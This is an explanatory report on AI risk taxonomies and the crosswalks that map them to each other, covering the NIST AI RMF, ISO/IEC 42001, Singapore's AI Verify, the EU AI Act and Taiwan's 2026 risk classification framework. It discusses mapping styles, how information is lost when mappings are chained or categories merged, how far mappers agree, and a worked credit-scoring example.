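# What gets lost when AI risk taxonomies are mapped to each other and adapted to local use

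## The risk lists, the controls and the crosswalks between them

Governments, standards bodies and industry groups keep lists of the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) and the measures organisations should take against them. The lists overlap but differ, and a firm that sells in several countries often has to work with more than one. Issuers and users of the lists therefore publish crosswalks, which are tables that match the entries in one document to those in another. A firm can use a crosswalk to see how its work under one list might apply to another.

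The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards, hosts a crosswalk between its AI Risk Management Framework and ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI inside an organisation. In one row, the left column lists the framework's Govern 1.3, which describes an organisation that has procedures for deciding how much risk management it needs, given its risk tolerance (the amount of risk it is ready to bear). The right column lists three ISO/IEC 42001 clauses: 6.1.1 General, 6.1.2 AI risk assessment and 6.1.3 AI risk treatment.

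This row shows a compliance officer where to look. If the firm already follows Govern 1.3, its documents on risk tolerance probably bear on those three clauses, and an auditor who asks about clause 6.1.2 can start from the same documents. But the row doesn't show whether meeting the three clauses also satisfies Govern 1.3, whether the reverse is true, or which of the clauses, if any, deals with risk tolerance. The right-hand column gives only the titles of the ISO clauses, and their full text is in a standard that ISO sells. NIST's *Crosswalk Documents* lists Microsoft as the provider, and Microsoft worked from the final draft of ISO/IEC 42001, so the row also has to be checked against the published standard.

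Crosswalks differ in how much detail they include. In *Crosswalk Between NIST AI Risk Management Framework* (2025), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), both columns contain only codes, such as GV-1.2-002 on the left and Robustness 6.7.1 and Accountability 9.1.1 on the right. Secure Controls Framework's *Set Theory Relationship Mapping (STRM) NIST AI 600-1* (2025) also gives every link a label, such as "Intersects With".

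### Terms

A risk taxonomy is an organised list of risk categories, usually in two or more levels. A risk category is an entry at any level of the list. For example, Taiwan's taxonomy has a broad category for flaws in the technical design of AI systems and, under it, a narrower one for security holes and attacks.

A control is a measure that an organisation must or should take to reduce a risk, such as a test, a record or an approval step. AI Verify Foundation's *Crosswalk* (2024), which matches ISO/IEC 42001 to Singapore's testing framework, includes these controls from the standard's Annex A: "Reporting of concerns" (A.3.3), "Data resources" (A.4.3) and a process for assessing the impact of an AI system (A.5.2).

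A crosswalk is a published table that matches entries in one document to entries in another. Each match is called a mapping, so the row on Govern 1.3 contains three mappings.

NIST uses two of these words differently. "Map" is the name of one of the four parts of its framework and means working out the context in which an organisation will use a system. A "category" is a group of desired outcomes, such as having trained and accountable staff, not a type of risk.

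### The documents

Ten documents recur in the crosswalks and comparisons that matter here. They differ in legal force, and also in what an entry is.

| Document | Issuer and date | Legal status | What its entries are |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 23894 | International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), 2023 | Voluntary guidance | Steps for managing AI risk, with annexes on objectives and sources of risk |
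| ISO/IEC 42001 | ISO and IEC, 2023 | Voluntary; auditors can certify a firm against it | Requirements for a management system, and controls in Annex A |
| ISO/IEC 42005 | ISO and IEC, 2025 | Voluntary guidance | Steps for assessing how an AI system affects people and society |
| AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) 1.0 | NIST, 26 January 2023 | Voluntary; under revision | Outcomes, under the functions govern, map, measure and manage |
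| Generative AI Profile (NIST AI 600-1) | NIST, 26 July 2024 | Voluntary | Risks of generative AI, and suggested actions against them |
| MIT AI Risk Repository | Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and elsewhere, 2024, with later updates | None; a research database | Risks collected from published frameworks, sorted by cause and by domain |
| EU AI Act | European Union, in force since 1 August 2024 | Binding law that applies in stages | Prohibited practices, and duties that depend on the system and on the firm's role |
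| AI Verify testing framework | Singapore, 2022, since extended to generative AI | Voluntary self-assessment | Processes under 11 principles, with the evidence for each |
| AI Basic Act | Taiwan, in force since 14 January 2026 | Binding law, addressed mainly to government | Principles, and tasks for ministries |
| AI Risk Classification Framework v1.0 | Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs, 7 July 2026 | Procedure for regulators; does not directly bind private parties | Twenty risk subtypes in three groups, and a four-step procedure |

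ISO/IEC 42001 is the only one of the three ISO/IEC documents that contains requirements. Mapping one of its clauses to a passage of 23894 therefore links something an auditor can check to advice. The MIT repository differs from the other nine because nobody can comply with it. It collects risks from other frameworks, which makes it useful as a common list to compare a national one against.

Only the EU AI Act places duties directly on private firms across the economy and backs them with fines. Its bans and its rules for general-purpose models were scheduled to apply before most of its duties for high-risk systems.

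The AI RMF, which NIST offers for voluntary use, is the document most likely to change soon. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page carries a notice that version 1.0 is under revision, and the revision was still in progress in August 2026. In a second notice, above the online text of *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), NIST explains that the White House told it, in the AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025, to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion.

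Those deletions would affect existing crosswalks. In the crosswalk from the AI RMF to AI Verify, NIST (2023) matched Govern 3, the category on workforce diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility, to entries under eight of Singapore's eleven principles. If NIST strikes or rewrites Govern 3, all of those mappings lose the NIST text they were based on, even though Singapore has changed nothing. Taiwan's ministry put misleading information and environmental harm on its list in July 2026, so the deletions may soon leave the American and Taiwanese documents with fewer subjects in common.

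NIST has begun to change its vocabulary as well. Its topic page on AI, now titled *Super intelligence* (NIST, 2017, last modified on 30 September 2026), still lists the AI Risk Management Framework under the old name. In November, when NIST (2026) announced a draft taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, it wrote "SI systems" where its older documents use "AI systems". Anyone matching terms across old and new NIST documents will have to allow for this change.

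The Generative AI Profile in *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (Autio, Schwartz and colleagues, 2024) lists suggested actions under the outcomes of the AI RMF. For example, the code GV-1.3-001 marks the first action under Govern 1.3. Crosswalks therefore link to NIST's work at different levels of detail. The 2023 table for AI Verify starts from whole categories such as Govern 1, the table for ISO/IEC 42001 from subcategories such as Govern 1.3, and Singapore's 2025 table from single actions.

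AI Verify expanded between one crosswalk and the next. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) and data protection commission announced it in May 2022. The Future of Privacy Forum (FPF), a think tank, published a guide to the first crosswalk, *Explaining the Crosswalk Between Singapore's AI Verify Testing Framework*. The tool it describes is for supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, and was not designed for generative AI. AI Verify set no pass mark. Firms tested their own systems or had a third party do so, and chose whom to show the results to.

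The current version also covers generative AI. In AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Testing Framework*, each principle has desired outcomes, processes that lead to them and documentary evidence that a firm has carried out those processes. The safety codes, a rough measure of the framework's growth, run to 4.6 in the 2023 crosswalk and to 4.10.2 in the 2025 one. A reader who uses one edition of AI Verify with a crosswalk made for another may therefore look up a code and find the wrong entry, or none.

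### Why governments and firms make crosswalks

Cost is the reason that crosswalk makers give most openly. The 2023 crosswalk between NIST and Singapore was meant to "reduce industry's cost to meet multiple requirements", in words that FPF quotes. A firm would document a practice once and file it under two headings. FPF gives no figure for the saving, which depends largely on how closely the two headings agree.

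That crosswalk also relates to trade. The two governments drew it up within the Singapore–US Partnership for Growth and Innovation, and FPF stresses its use to organisations active in both countries. The AI RMF and AI Verify are both voluntary, so neither by itself keeps a product out of a market. The crosswalk presumably helps organisations deal with customers and investors, some of whom ask for one framework and some for the other.

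A shared vocabulary is a more modest aim, and arguably has to come first. Japan's AI Safety Institute worked in that order, covering terminology in its first crosswalk with NIST in April 2024 and concepts in its second that September.

NIST also has its own interest in crosswalks, because they are a way to spread its AI RMF. Its roadmap for the framework lists first the priority of aligning with international standards and producing crosswalks to them. NIST explains elsewhere that the framework becomes more valuable as a resource if international standards take it up.

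NIST lists about a dozen crosswalks, many of them made by organizations that mapped their own documents to NIST's. IMDA mapped AI Verify, a Korean standards association mapped its guidebook on trustworthy AI, and BSA, a trade group of software companies, mapped its framework for building trust in AI. These organizations know their own documents best, but they also have a reason to find that those documents cover a great deal.

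NIST's checks do little to correct for this. To be listed, a crosswalk must reflect the AI RMF accurately and must not advertise a product or service. NIST does not require the same accuracy about the other document. It does require that the other document be free to read online, yet the list includes ISO standards, which are generally not free. A listing does not imply that NIST endorses the other document, and NIST adds that neither document need cover the other comprehensively.

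That is much less than FPF promises when it describes the 2023 crosswalk as a guide to how adopting one framework can meet the criteria of the other. IMDA is more careful about its 2025 table, which it offers as support for organisations that want to align their work with American and Singaporean recommendations. IMDA's description is safer to rely on, because a table that need not be comprehensive, and whose publisher vouches for one column at most, can help a firm find the relevant part of the second framework but cannot establish that the firm has followed it.

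### Taiwan's legal duty to connect

Taiwan's legislature passed the AI Basic Act (*人工智慧基本法*, 2026) on 23 December 2025, and it took effect on 14 January 2026. Article 16 requires the Ministry of Digital Affairs (MODA) to consult international standards or norms and promote an AI risk classification framework that connects with international ones. MODA must also help the ministries and agencies that regulate particular industries to write risk-based rules. Where the risks of AI in their field call for rules, these authorities must follow the framework in writing them. They must also help industries draw up their own guidelines. Article 18 gives the government two years from the Act's start, until January 2028, to bring its laws and regulations into line with the Act.

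Article 16 uses the Chinese verb 介接 for "connect", a word engineers use for joining one computer system to another. The Act does not specify a standard or define when a framework counts as connected. MODA could satisfy the wording by borrowing categories from abroad, citing foreign documents, or publishing a crosswalk, and these would be very different degrees of connection.

MODA sent a draft of its risk classification framework to the Executive Yuan, Taiwan's cabinet, in March 2026 and published version 1.0 on 7 July. *人工智慧風險分類框架* (2026) mentions ISO documents 23894 and 42001 in only one place, as examples of resources that a sectoral authority can recommend to firms when encouraging them to regulate themselves. MODA also commits to reviewing its risk types regularly in light of new research and changes in international standards. The framework contains no crosswalk, so a bank in Taipei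 that already works to ISO/IEC 42001 has no official table relating the standard's controls to the twenty Taiwanese risk subtypes, and has to draw up its own or wait for its regulator.

Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs (MODA) wrote its AI risk classification framework for sectoral authorities and excluded military uses. *MODA Establishes the Artificial Intelligence Risk Classification Framework*, by Tseng and Cheng of the Taiwanese law firm Lee and Li, points out that the framework does not at present directly bind AI applications by non-government entities. The law firm Baker McKenzie expects sector regulators to build on the framework and set the detailed obligations. If so, a firm's obligations under a given risk category will depend on which authority regulates the firm.

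The framework's English name is unsettled. On its English-language page *Artificial Intelligence Basic Act*, MODA announced it as an "AI Risk Taxonomy and Assessment Framework", while the lawyers call it a classification framework. "Taxonomy" fits the list of subtypes better, because the Chinese word, 分類, means sorting into kinds. An English reader may expect a "classification" to rank uses of AI by severity, roughly as the EU AI Act does. MODA's twenty subtypes are not ranked this way, and the sectoral authority decides separately whether a particular use is high-risk.

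## What a mapping between two entries asserts

Many crosswalks link two entries without showing how they are related, as in the row on Govern 1.3. *Mapping Relationships Between Documentary Standards, Regulations, Frameworks, and Guidelines* (NIST IR 8477; Scarfone, Souppaya and Fagan, 2024) gives an example from cybersecurity. A table might link one standard's control on identity governance to NIST's control AC-2, on account management. The two controls might be equivalent or merely overlap, or one might be part of the other or a prerequisite for it.

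IR 8477 covers cybersecurity and privacy, though NIST expects the approach to work for other subjects. AI crosswalks have the same gap, and the documents they link are often less alike. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026) argues that most crosswalks match controls without properly addressing differences in legal status, who is governed and what counts as a risk. A mapping from a voluntary outcome to a legal duty can fail on any of these points even if the two texts have nearly the same wording.

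### Four styles of mapping

IR 8477 defines four styles, which differ in what the mapper has to state about each pair.

A **concept crosswalk** shows only that two entries are related. If it links "test the chatbot for leaks of personal data" to "privacy", the reader learns that the "privacy" entry is worth looking up. The NIST-hosted tables for ISO/IEC 42001 and AI Verify are concept crosswalks. This style suits mappers who have little time or only want to point to further reading.

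A **supportive mapping** records how one entry helps to achieve another. The mapper chooses a relationship type, meaning the sense in which the two entries correspond: supports, is supported by, identical (the same words), equivalent (the same meaning in other words), contrary, or no relationship. Two controls would be contrary if one required a firm to delete users' prompts after 30 days and the other required it to keep them for six months.

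A mapper who labels a relationship "supports" can add one of three properties. Suppose a framework requires a firm to assess the risk of every AI system it uses. Listing those systems *precedes* the assessment, because the firm can't assess a system it has overlooked. Estimating how likely each harm is is *integral to* the assessment. A workshop with customer-service staff is an *example of* a way to do part of it, and the firm could choose another way. The difference matters to an auditor because a firm that skipped the workshop may still have met the requirement, while a firm that made no estimates has not.

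A **set theory mapping** compares what two entries cover, and has five types: subset of, superset of, equal, intersects with and no relationship. For example, "leaks of personal data" is a subset of "privacy harms". "Privacy harms" intersects with "security failures" because the theft of chat logs is both, but covert surveillance by a system's owner is only a privacy harm and sabotage of a model is only a security failure.

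The mapper must also give a rationale, which states whether the entries are being compared by wording (syntactic), meaning (semantic) or results (functional). For example, "test the model for bias before release" and "evaluate fairness prior to deployment" share no words, so they have no relationship by wording. They are equal by meaning if the two documents use "bias" and "fairness" for the same thing. If one document calls for comparisons by sex and nationality and the other by sex and age, the entries only intersect by results. IR 8477 gives a real example, two NIST entries on access that differ in word order and in using "users" or "individuals". They intersect by wording, and are equal by meaning if those two words refer to the same people.

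A **structural mapping** records that one entry contains another. For example, Govern 1 in NIST's AI framework contains Govern 1.3. This is the most objective style of mapping, because the mapper only copies a hierarchy that already exists. But it doesn't show whether a firm needs the smaller entry to achieve the larger one.

Anyone can turn a labelled mapping into a plain crosswalk by deleting the labels, but restoring them means comparing the texts again. Some labels can be converted into others. Scarfone and colleagues convert "subset of" to "supports (integral to)" and "equal" to "equivalent", but they give no conversion for "intersects with", because it shows that two entries overlap without showing how. This limit affects tables such as the Secure Controls Framework's, which has "Intersects With" as one of its labels.

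### Direction and purpose

IR 8477 asks mappers to write down five assumptions before they start: who will use the mapping, why, what kinds of entry it links, in which direction it runs and how exhaustive it is. It adds that stating the direction is often unnecessary, since many mappings have an obvious direction or none at all. This is reasonable for mappings with labels such as "subset of", which already give a direction. It is less safe when a firm uses an unlabelled crosswalk to decide where it can reuse its compliance evidence.

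Suppose control A consists of tests for leaks of personal data, and control B covers managing leaks, excessive data collection and surveillance, and includes the same tests. A firm that has done everything under B has also done A, but a firm that has done only A still has most of B to do. A two-column table that pairs A with B without labelling the relationship doesn't show this difference.

Which pairs belong in the table depends on the mapping's purpose. A loose connection may be useful in a reading guide but misleading in an audit checklist. IR 8477 advises mappers to record the strongest direct relationships and leave out the tenuous ones, which would otherwise overwhelm the table. An empty cell can therefore mean either that an entry has no counterpart in the other document or that the mapper thought the link too weak to list. A compliance officer looking for gaps needs to know which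 of the two it means.

### Why mappings do not chain

A firm that has one crosswalk from A to B and another from B to C can't infer the links from A to C if the crosswalks only say "intersects". Suppose category A covers leaks of personal data, covert surveillance and the re-identification of people in anonymous records. Category B covers leaks of personal data and theft of the model. A and B intersect, and B also intersects with each of the following versions of category C.

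| Category C covers | Shared by B and C | Relationship of A to C |
|---|---|---|
| Model theft, copying of artworks | Model theft | No relationship |
| Model theft, surveillance | Model theft | Intersects with |
| Leaks, surveillance | Leaks | Superset of |
| Leaks, surveillance, re-identification | Leaks | Equal |
| Leaks, surveillance, re-identification, copying of artworks | Leaks | Subset of |

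If A intersects with B and B intersects with C, A and C could still have any of the five relationship types. If A covers the same harms as B, and B the same as C, then A covers the same harms as C. Similarly, if A is a subset of B and B is a subset of C, then A is a subset of C, but this doesn't follow if one of the two relationships is reversed. "Supports" is less clear. Scarfone and colleagues warn against assuming that A supports B in the same way that B supports C, because the meaning of "supports" depends on the purpose of each mapping.

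NIST runs an online catalogue of mappings, with a tool that chains them together. In *National Online Informative References (OLIR) Program*, Keller, Quinn and colleagues (2024) show how the tool links a requirement in one NIST security publication, through a control in a second, to four entries in a third. They describe entries linked this way as only "potentially related", and the derived links as neither verified nor authoritative. They add that implementing one entry does not imply compliance with the other, even when the relationship between the two is "equal".

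Two entries linked by a chain of "equal" mappings may not be equal to each other, because "equal" entries in NIST's usage need not be identical, and small differences can add up over several links. The rationale can also change from one link to the next, for instance if the first mapper compared meanings and the second compared results.

*Lost in Translation?* (Tordai, Ghazvinian and colleagues) tests how often chains of two equivalence or near-equivalence links hold. Experts judged samples of links between large vocabularies in biomedicine, cultural heritage and libraries. In biomedicine, about 576,000 links that were 94% correct produced about 600,000 chained links that were 92% correct, compared with the 88% expected if errors were independent and any error broke the chain. For biomedical chains that joined terms with no similar names, the share fell to 68%. In the other two fields, between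 74% and 90% of chained links were correct.

These results are encouraging for short names of things, such as "skull" and "cranium". AI controls are mostly sentences with conditions and exceptions, and two controls seldom match as closely as those names do. Chains of mappings between AI frameworks are therefore likely to do worse, though Tordai and colleagues' figures can't be used to estimate how much worse.

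### How much merging loses

Merging happens when several entries in one document share a single counterpart in the other. Information theory offers a measure of what this loses. Call the source list S and the target list T. The uncertainty about the source entry that remains once we know the target entry is the conditional entropy:

H(S|T) = − Σ p(s,t) log₂ p(s|t)

Here p(s,t) is the probability that a case falls under both source entry s and target entry t, and p(s|t) is the probability of s given t. The result is in bits, where one bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. If a crosswalk merges four equally likely categories into one, a reader who sees only the merged category needs two such questions to recover the original, so the loss is log₂ 4 = 2 bits.

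For a whole list, the measure averages the loss over the entries. Eight equally likely categories, for example, carry 3 bits. If a crosswalk merges four of them into one target and two into another, and gives each of the last two its own target, half of all cases lose 2 bits, a quarter lose 1 bit and a quarter lose nothing. The average loss is 1.25 bits.

In a larger case, *UGAF-ITS* (Butt, Iqbal and Iqbal, 2026) consolidates 154 obligations from ISO/IEC 42001, the EU AI Act and the AI RMF into 12 controls for intelligent transport systems. If the obligations were equally likely to matter and each went to one control, the merging would lose at least 3.7 of the 7.3 bits needed to identify an obligation. *UGAF-ITS* keeps links from each control back to its source clauses, so someone with the full catalogue can undo the merging, but a manager who receives only the list of 12 controls cannot.

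The measure has a direction, like the mapping itself. An entry splits when it has several counterparts. If "privacy" splits into "leaks" and "surveillance", and nothing else maps to those two, anyone who sees either one knows that the source was "privacy", so H(S|T) is zero. Someone who knows only "privacy" can't tell which of the two applies, so H(T|S) is 1 bit if they are equally likely.

The measure's main weakness is that it ignores which distinctions matter. Merging two equally common categories loses 1 bit, whether they are "misspelled names" and "wrong dates" or "rude replies" and "instructions for making a weapon". Rare harms also add little to the measured loss. If one category accounts for 97% of cases and three others for 1% each, merging all four loses only about 0.24 bits, even if one of the three rare categories is catastrophic.

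The measure also handles omissions badly. If exactly one source category has no counterpart, the label "no counterpart" identifies it perfectly, so the loss is zero bits even though a firm that follows the target list has no entry for that harm. The measure also needs a probability for each source category. Counts of incidents, complaints or test failures would give different answers, and treating every category as equally likely is simple but arbitrary. The measure is useful for comparing how coarse two crosswalks of the same list are, but it can't show whether either is good enough for an audit.

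### Recording mappings for machines

Software can use a mapping only if it can read the relationship between the entries. The Simple Standard for Sharing Ontological Mappings (SSSOM) is a table format that makes this possible, with one mapping per row. It was made for ontologies, which are formal vocabularies of concepts and the relations between them. Mapping Commons' *SSSOM Official Data Model Documentation* requires every mapping to have a relationship type and a justification, such as manual curation. Author, reviewer, date and a confidence score from 0 to 1 are optional.

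One of its sample rows maps "apple" in a food company's database to "apple (whole)" in a public vocabulary, as an exact match with confidence 0.95. According to a comment, the mapper considered a broader term that would have included sliced apples. Few AI crosswalks give this much information about a single row.

Other optional fields address problems with plain crosswalks. One records the version of each source, which would help where codes change between editions, as they have in AI Verify. Another shows whether a row is part of a merge or a split. The entry "NoTermFound" records that a mapper looked for a counterpart and found none, which an empty cell doesn't show.

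The usual SSSOM relationship types line up roughly with NIST's.

| Set theory type | Supportive type | Nearest SSSOM type | Does it chain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | Equivalent | Exact match | Yes |
| Subset of | Supports (integral to) | Broad match | Yes |
| Superset of | Is supported by (integral to) | Narrow match | Yes |
| Intersects with | No automatic conversion | Related match | No |

The fit is loose in places. Mapping Commons' *The SSSOM data model* defines a related match as two entries "associated in some unspecified way", which is even vaguer than an intersection. It defines an exact match by whether two terms are interchangeable in information retrieval. Two controls could pass that test and still require different evidence. Mapping Commons' *Applying Chaining Rules* treats exact, broad and narrow matches as safe to chain by default and excludes related matches. Links that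 a program infers by chaining should be tagged as inferred, so that users can tell them from links that a person checked.

IBM uses SSSOM in AI Atlas Nexus, an open-source tool that links lists of AI risks. *Risk Atlas Nexus* (Vejsbjerg, Nair and colleagues, 2026) describes a version with nine taxonomies, including NIST's, MIT's and IBM's own. A user describes an application, such as a chatbot that assesses patients' symptoms, and a language model proposes risks. For each risk, the tool shows related risks from other taxonomies, along with controls and tests. The paper reports more than 5,700 visits to the online demonstration and positive informal feedback, but no test of whether the mappings are right.

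The tool doesn't always make full use of the format. *AI Risk Atlas* (Bagehorn, Brimijoin and colleagues, 2025) reproduces IBM's page on hallucination, which lists two "Related Risks". One is NIST's "confabulation", which is nearly a synonym. The other is "overreliance", a term from the security group OWASP for people trusting a model's output too much. A control that makes a model more accurate directly addresses confabulation, but it may do nothing about overreliance and could even encourage it.

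One sample row in IBM's *Preparing taxonomy mappings*, a guide for contributors, links "Violent Crimes" to IBM's "Harmful output" as a related match. Another links "Nonviolent Crimes" to the same risk with the still weaker "see also". The rows include an author and a date but no confidence score. The guide also shows how to use software to propose mappings, either by comparing numerical representations of the texts or by asking a language model whether two risks might be related. It calls human verification of the results essential.

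### How far mappers agree

A confidence score records how sure one mapper is. A stronger check is to have several people map the same entries independently and compare the results. No published study appears to have done this for mappings from one AI framework to another, with either human experts or language models. The closest evidence comes from cybersecurity and from studies that sort passages of text into AI risk categories.

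Hamer, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *Your ATs to Ts*, matched techniques for attacking software supply chains to tasks that defend against them. They used four methods: chaining existing crosswalks, asking a language model, matching the tasks to the countermeasures that the attack catalogue lists for each technique, and reading reports of real attacks. The methods produced 4,458 distinct candidate mappings. Agreement between the methods was low, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.1 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance). Hamer and colleagues kept only the 251 mappings that at least three methods produced.

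People agreed much more once they had a narrow question to answer. For a 2026 update, two researchers independently judged 437 of the remaining candidates and reached a Cohen's kappa, a similar measure, of 0.85. At least two methods had proposed each of the 437, but the update added only 79 mappings. So it seems that experts usually reject a link even when two methods agree on it.

Hamer and colleagues also tested language models on 150 pairs that two of the authors had judged and then discussed. The model they chose, GPT-4o-mini, gave the same answer as they did on 82% of the pairs. This figure may overstate how well the model judges pairs, because most randomly drawn pairs are probably unrelated, so a model that always answered "no" would also score well.

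*AspisAI* (2026) made a much smaller comparison, checking seven of its own links between NIST's Cybersecurity Framework and ISO controls against NIST's official references. Four matched exactly. The other three pointed to different controls in the same ISO family, and the paper does not count them as genuine errors. An auditor might, because a firm has to show evidence for a particular control rather than for its family.

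Coders often disagree about which AI risk categories apply to a passage. In *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), people and a language model, GPT-5.2, coded 500 passages from company documents against the 24 risks in the MIT repository. Pairs of human coders reached kappas between 0.43 and 0.72 on whether a passage acknowledged any AI risk, and the model and a human reached kappas between 0.64 and 0.88. The average overlap between two humans' labels for which risks a passage acknowledged was 0.48 to 0.64, where 1 means identical sets of labels, and the overlap between the model's and a human's was 0.51 to 0.76.

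The model therefore agreed with people at least as well as those people agreed with each other. This supports using models to propose labels, but the human figures matter more for crosswalks. If two trained readers often assign different risks to the same paragraph, two experts who map whole frameworks to those 24 risks will probably produce noticeably different tables. The comparison is indirect because company reports are vaguer than standards.

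Broader categories help somewhat. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025) used a language model to sort the MIT repository's entries into seven classes, with 83% accuracy against the repository's manual coding. Many of the mismatches were arguable. One entry describes how generated content can spread false information, discrimination and privacy leaks. The model filed it under misinformation, and the repository's coders filed it under discrimination. A crosswalk with one target per row would force the same choice, and the row would not show that another category fit almost as well.

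Human review of a model's proposals differs from independent agreement. *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (2025) sorted measures from 13 documents into one taxonomy. A language model recommended a class for each measure, an author accepted or changed it, and several authors then cross-checked the results for consistency. This catches obvious mistakes, but a reviewer who has seen a plausible answer may accept it even if they would have chosen a different one on their own.

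Butt and colleagues evaluated their 12 controls with their own software, which checked, among other things, that every link between an obligation and a piece of evidence could be followed in both directions. A link can pass that check even if it joins an obligation to a control that doesn't fit it. Butt and colleagues acknowledge that outside practitioners haven't yet assessed whether the controls make an organisation ready to comply.

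## What each framework means by a risk

Labels such as "subset of" and "equal" work only if the two entries are the same sort of thing, and in AI frameworks they often aren't. An entry in one framework may be a use of AI, such as scoring loan applicants, while an entry in another is a kind of harm, such as discrimination. These two entries are related, but neither is a subset of the other.

### Five kinds of entry

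The EU AI Act's general definition of risk is the "probability of an occurrence of harm" combined with "the severity of that harm", as given in *Article 3*, the European Commission's online copy of the Act's definitions. The EU's 2023 regulation on general product safety has almost the same definition, reproduced in *Risk*, a glossary entry from the EU's railway agency, ERA. This kind of definition suits a product such as an electric heater, because engineers can estimate how often a fault will occur and how badly it could burn someone.

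A firm uses the Act's lists, not this definition, to find out whether its AI system is high-risk. The European Commission's *AI Act* explains the Act's four levels of risk to the public. The Act bans practices at the top level, such as social scoring. Most of its duties apply to high-risk systems, while limited-risk systems must meet transparency rules and the rest face few rules or none. A system is high-risk if it is a product, or the safety component of a product, that needs an outside check under the EU product laws listed in Annex I. It is also high-risk if its use is listed in Annex III, which names particular uses in eight areas, such as education, employment and law enforcement.

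The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) treat the Annex III list as exhaustive. The "only relevant determinant" is whether the system's intended purpose includes a listed use. The provider sets that purpose in its instructions, sales materials and technical documentation, and having a person make the final decision doesn't change the purpose. Excluding high-risk uses in the terms of service doesn't keep a system out of the high-risk category if the provider's marketing promotes those uses. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively.

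Lawmakers weighed the risk of each use when they drew up the list, and the Commission must do the same for any use it adds. Under *Article 7 Amendments to Annex III*, a new use must fall in one of the eight areas and pose a risk "equivalent to, or greater than" that of the uses already listed. Individual systems get a narrower check. A provider can exempt a system that poses no significant risk, for example because it only converts job applications from one file format to another, but not if the system profiles people. The provider must run a risk-management process for any system that counts as high-risk, so most of the risk measurement comes after classification.

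ISO 31000, the general risk management standard that ISO/IEC 23894 adapts to AI, defines an organisation's risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives". The effect can be good or bad. If a bank aims to lend more, the chance that its scoring model will refuse good customers is a risk, and so is the chance that the model will find more of them than the bank expected. Two banks with the same model can face different risks because their objectives differ. ISO/IEC 42001 also requires a firm to assess how a system could affect individuals, groups and society.

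Europe's draft standard on AI risk management moves away from this tradition. iTeh's *AI Risk Management*, a catalogue entry from a seller of standards, describes the draft as "not intended for managing risk faced by organizations". The draft is meant to help firms meet regulatory requirements. A bank whose ISO risk register lists lost revenue and damage to its reputation would therefore have to start again from the harm to its customers.

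NIST adapted its definition from ISO 31000, but its version is closer to the EU's. In the AI RMF, risk is a "composite measure of an event's probability of occurring" and of how large the consequences would be. NIST counts harm to people, organisations and ecosystems, a term that covers the financial system as well as the natural environment. An organisation identifies the context in which it will use a system, measures the risks there and compares them with its own risk tolerance. NIST doesn't set that tolerance or list high-risk uses.

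In Taiwan's framework, MODA describes types of risk instead of giving a one-sentence definition. It has regulators assess each type against six protected interests: national security, fundamental rights, life, property, social order and the natural environment. If a use of AI could seriously harm any of these, the regulator for that sector should treat it as high-risk.

MODA calls its principle for this step "objective inherent risk" (客觀固有風險). The possibility of harm is enough, even if nobody has suffered any. The regulator must also disregard how existing laws, administrative measures or technical safeguards reduce the harm until the next step, when it decides how to respond. Under this principle, a remote chance of serious harm could be enough to make a use high-risk, whereas under the EU and NIST definitions a low probability lowers the risk. To balance this, regulators must also assess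 what society would lose by not adopting the AI.

Under AI Verify, a problem with a system is a shortfall against a principle such as fairness or explainability. The firm may have skipped a process, lack evidence that it carried out the process, or have a poor test result. A shortfall need not lead to harm. For example, a firm that never tested its model for bias falls short on fairness even if the model treats everyone alike.

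### One credit-scoring system, five results

Suppose a bank uses a model to score applicants for mortgages and consumer loans. In this invented example, 9,000 people from a majority group apply each year, and 8,000 of them would repay. Another 1,000 people apply from a minority group, and 900 of them would repay. The model wrongly refuses 160 (2%) of the majority applicants who would repay and 90 (10%) of the minority applicants who would. The bank loses $300 in profit on each of these 250 loans, or $75,000 in all.

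None of these numbers affects the EU classification. Annex III has a single entry, point 5(b), for systems meant to evaluate the creditworthiness of natural persons or establish their credit score. The bank's model falls under it because of its purpose, and so would a perfectly accurate model with the same purpose. The exemption for systems without significant risk would hardly ever apply, because it excludes profiling, and scoring a person's finances is almost by definition profiling. A law in force since 27 July 2026, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), postponed the resulting duties for Annex III uses to 2 December 2027.

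The facts that do matter to the EU classification are about who the bank scores, for which service and why. The European Commission draws these lines in its draft:

| System | High-risk under point 5(b)? |
|---|---|
| Scores people for mortgages or consumer credit | Yes |
| Scores people only for holiday loans or premium credit cards | No, because these services aren't essential |
| Only sets prices, using a score from another system | No |
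| Scores people and sets their prices in one integrated process | Yes |
| Mainly detects financial fraud, even if the result later feeds into a score | No |
| Only calculates how much capital the bank must hold | No |
| Scores companies from their accounts | No |

Some of these distinctions are hard to maintain. The Commission counts sole traders as natural persons, but one of its examples of a system outside the entry scores the owner of an unincorporated business using only business data. Such an owner's personal and business finances are often the same.

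Taiwan's framework splits the harms that this one EU entry is meant to prevent across at least two types. Type A2 covers AI whose decisions are hard to understand or explain, so that users distrust it and regulators struggle to supervise it, assign responsibility and correct errors. Type A7 covers unequal results for particular groups that come from skewed training data or the design of the algorithm. MODA's table of examples includes credit under both types. The A2 example is a person who is refused a credit rating and cannot appeal or get an explanation, and the A7 example is certain groups being shut out of basic financial services. Type B1, which covers overreliance on AI in fields such as finance, could also apply if loan officers simply accept the score.

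Both of MODA's credit examples are in the table's column for harm to property. The EU includes credit scoring mainly for its effect on people's rights, because it can cut them off from essential services and discriminate against them. MODA's examples are only illustrations, so a regulator could also find a threat to the right to equality. When judging how serious a harm is, the regulator must consider the vulnerability of disadvantaged groups.

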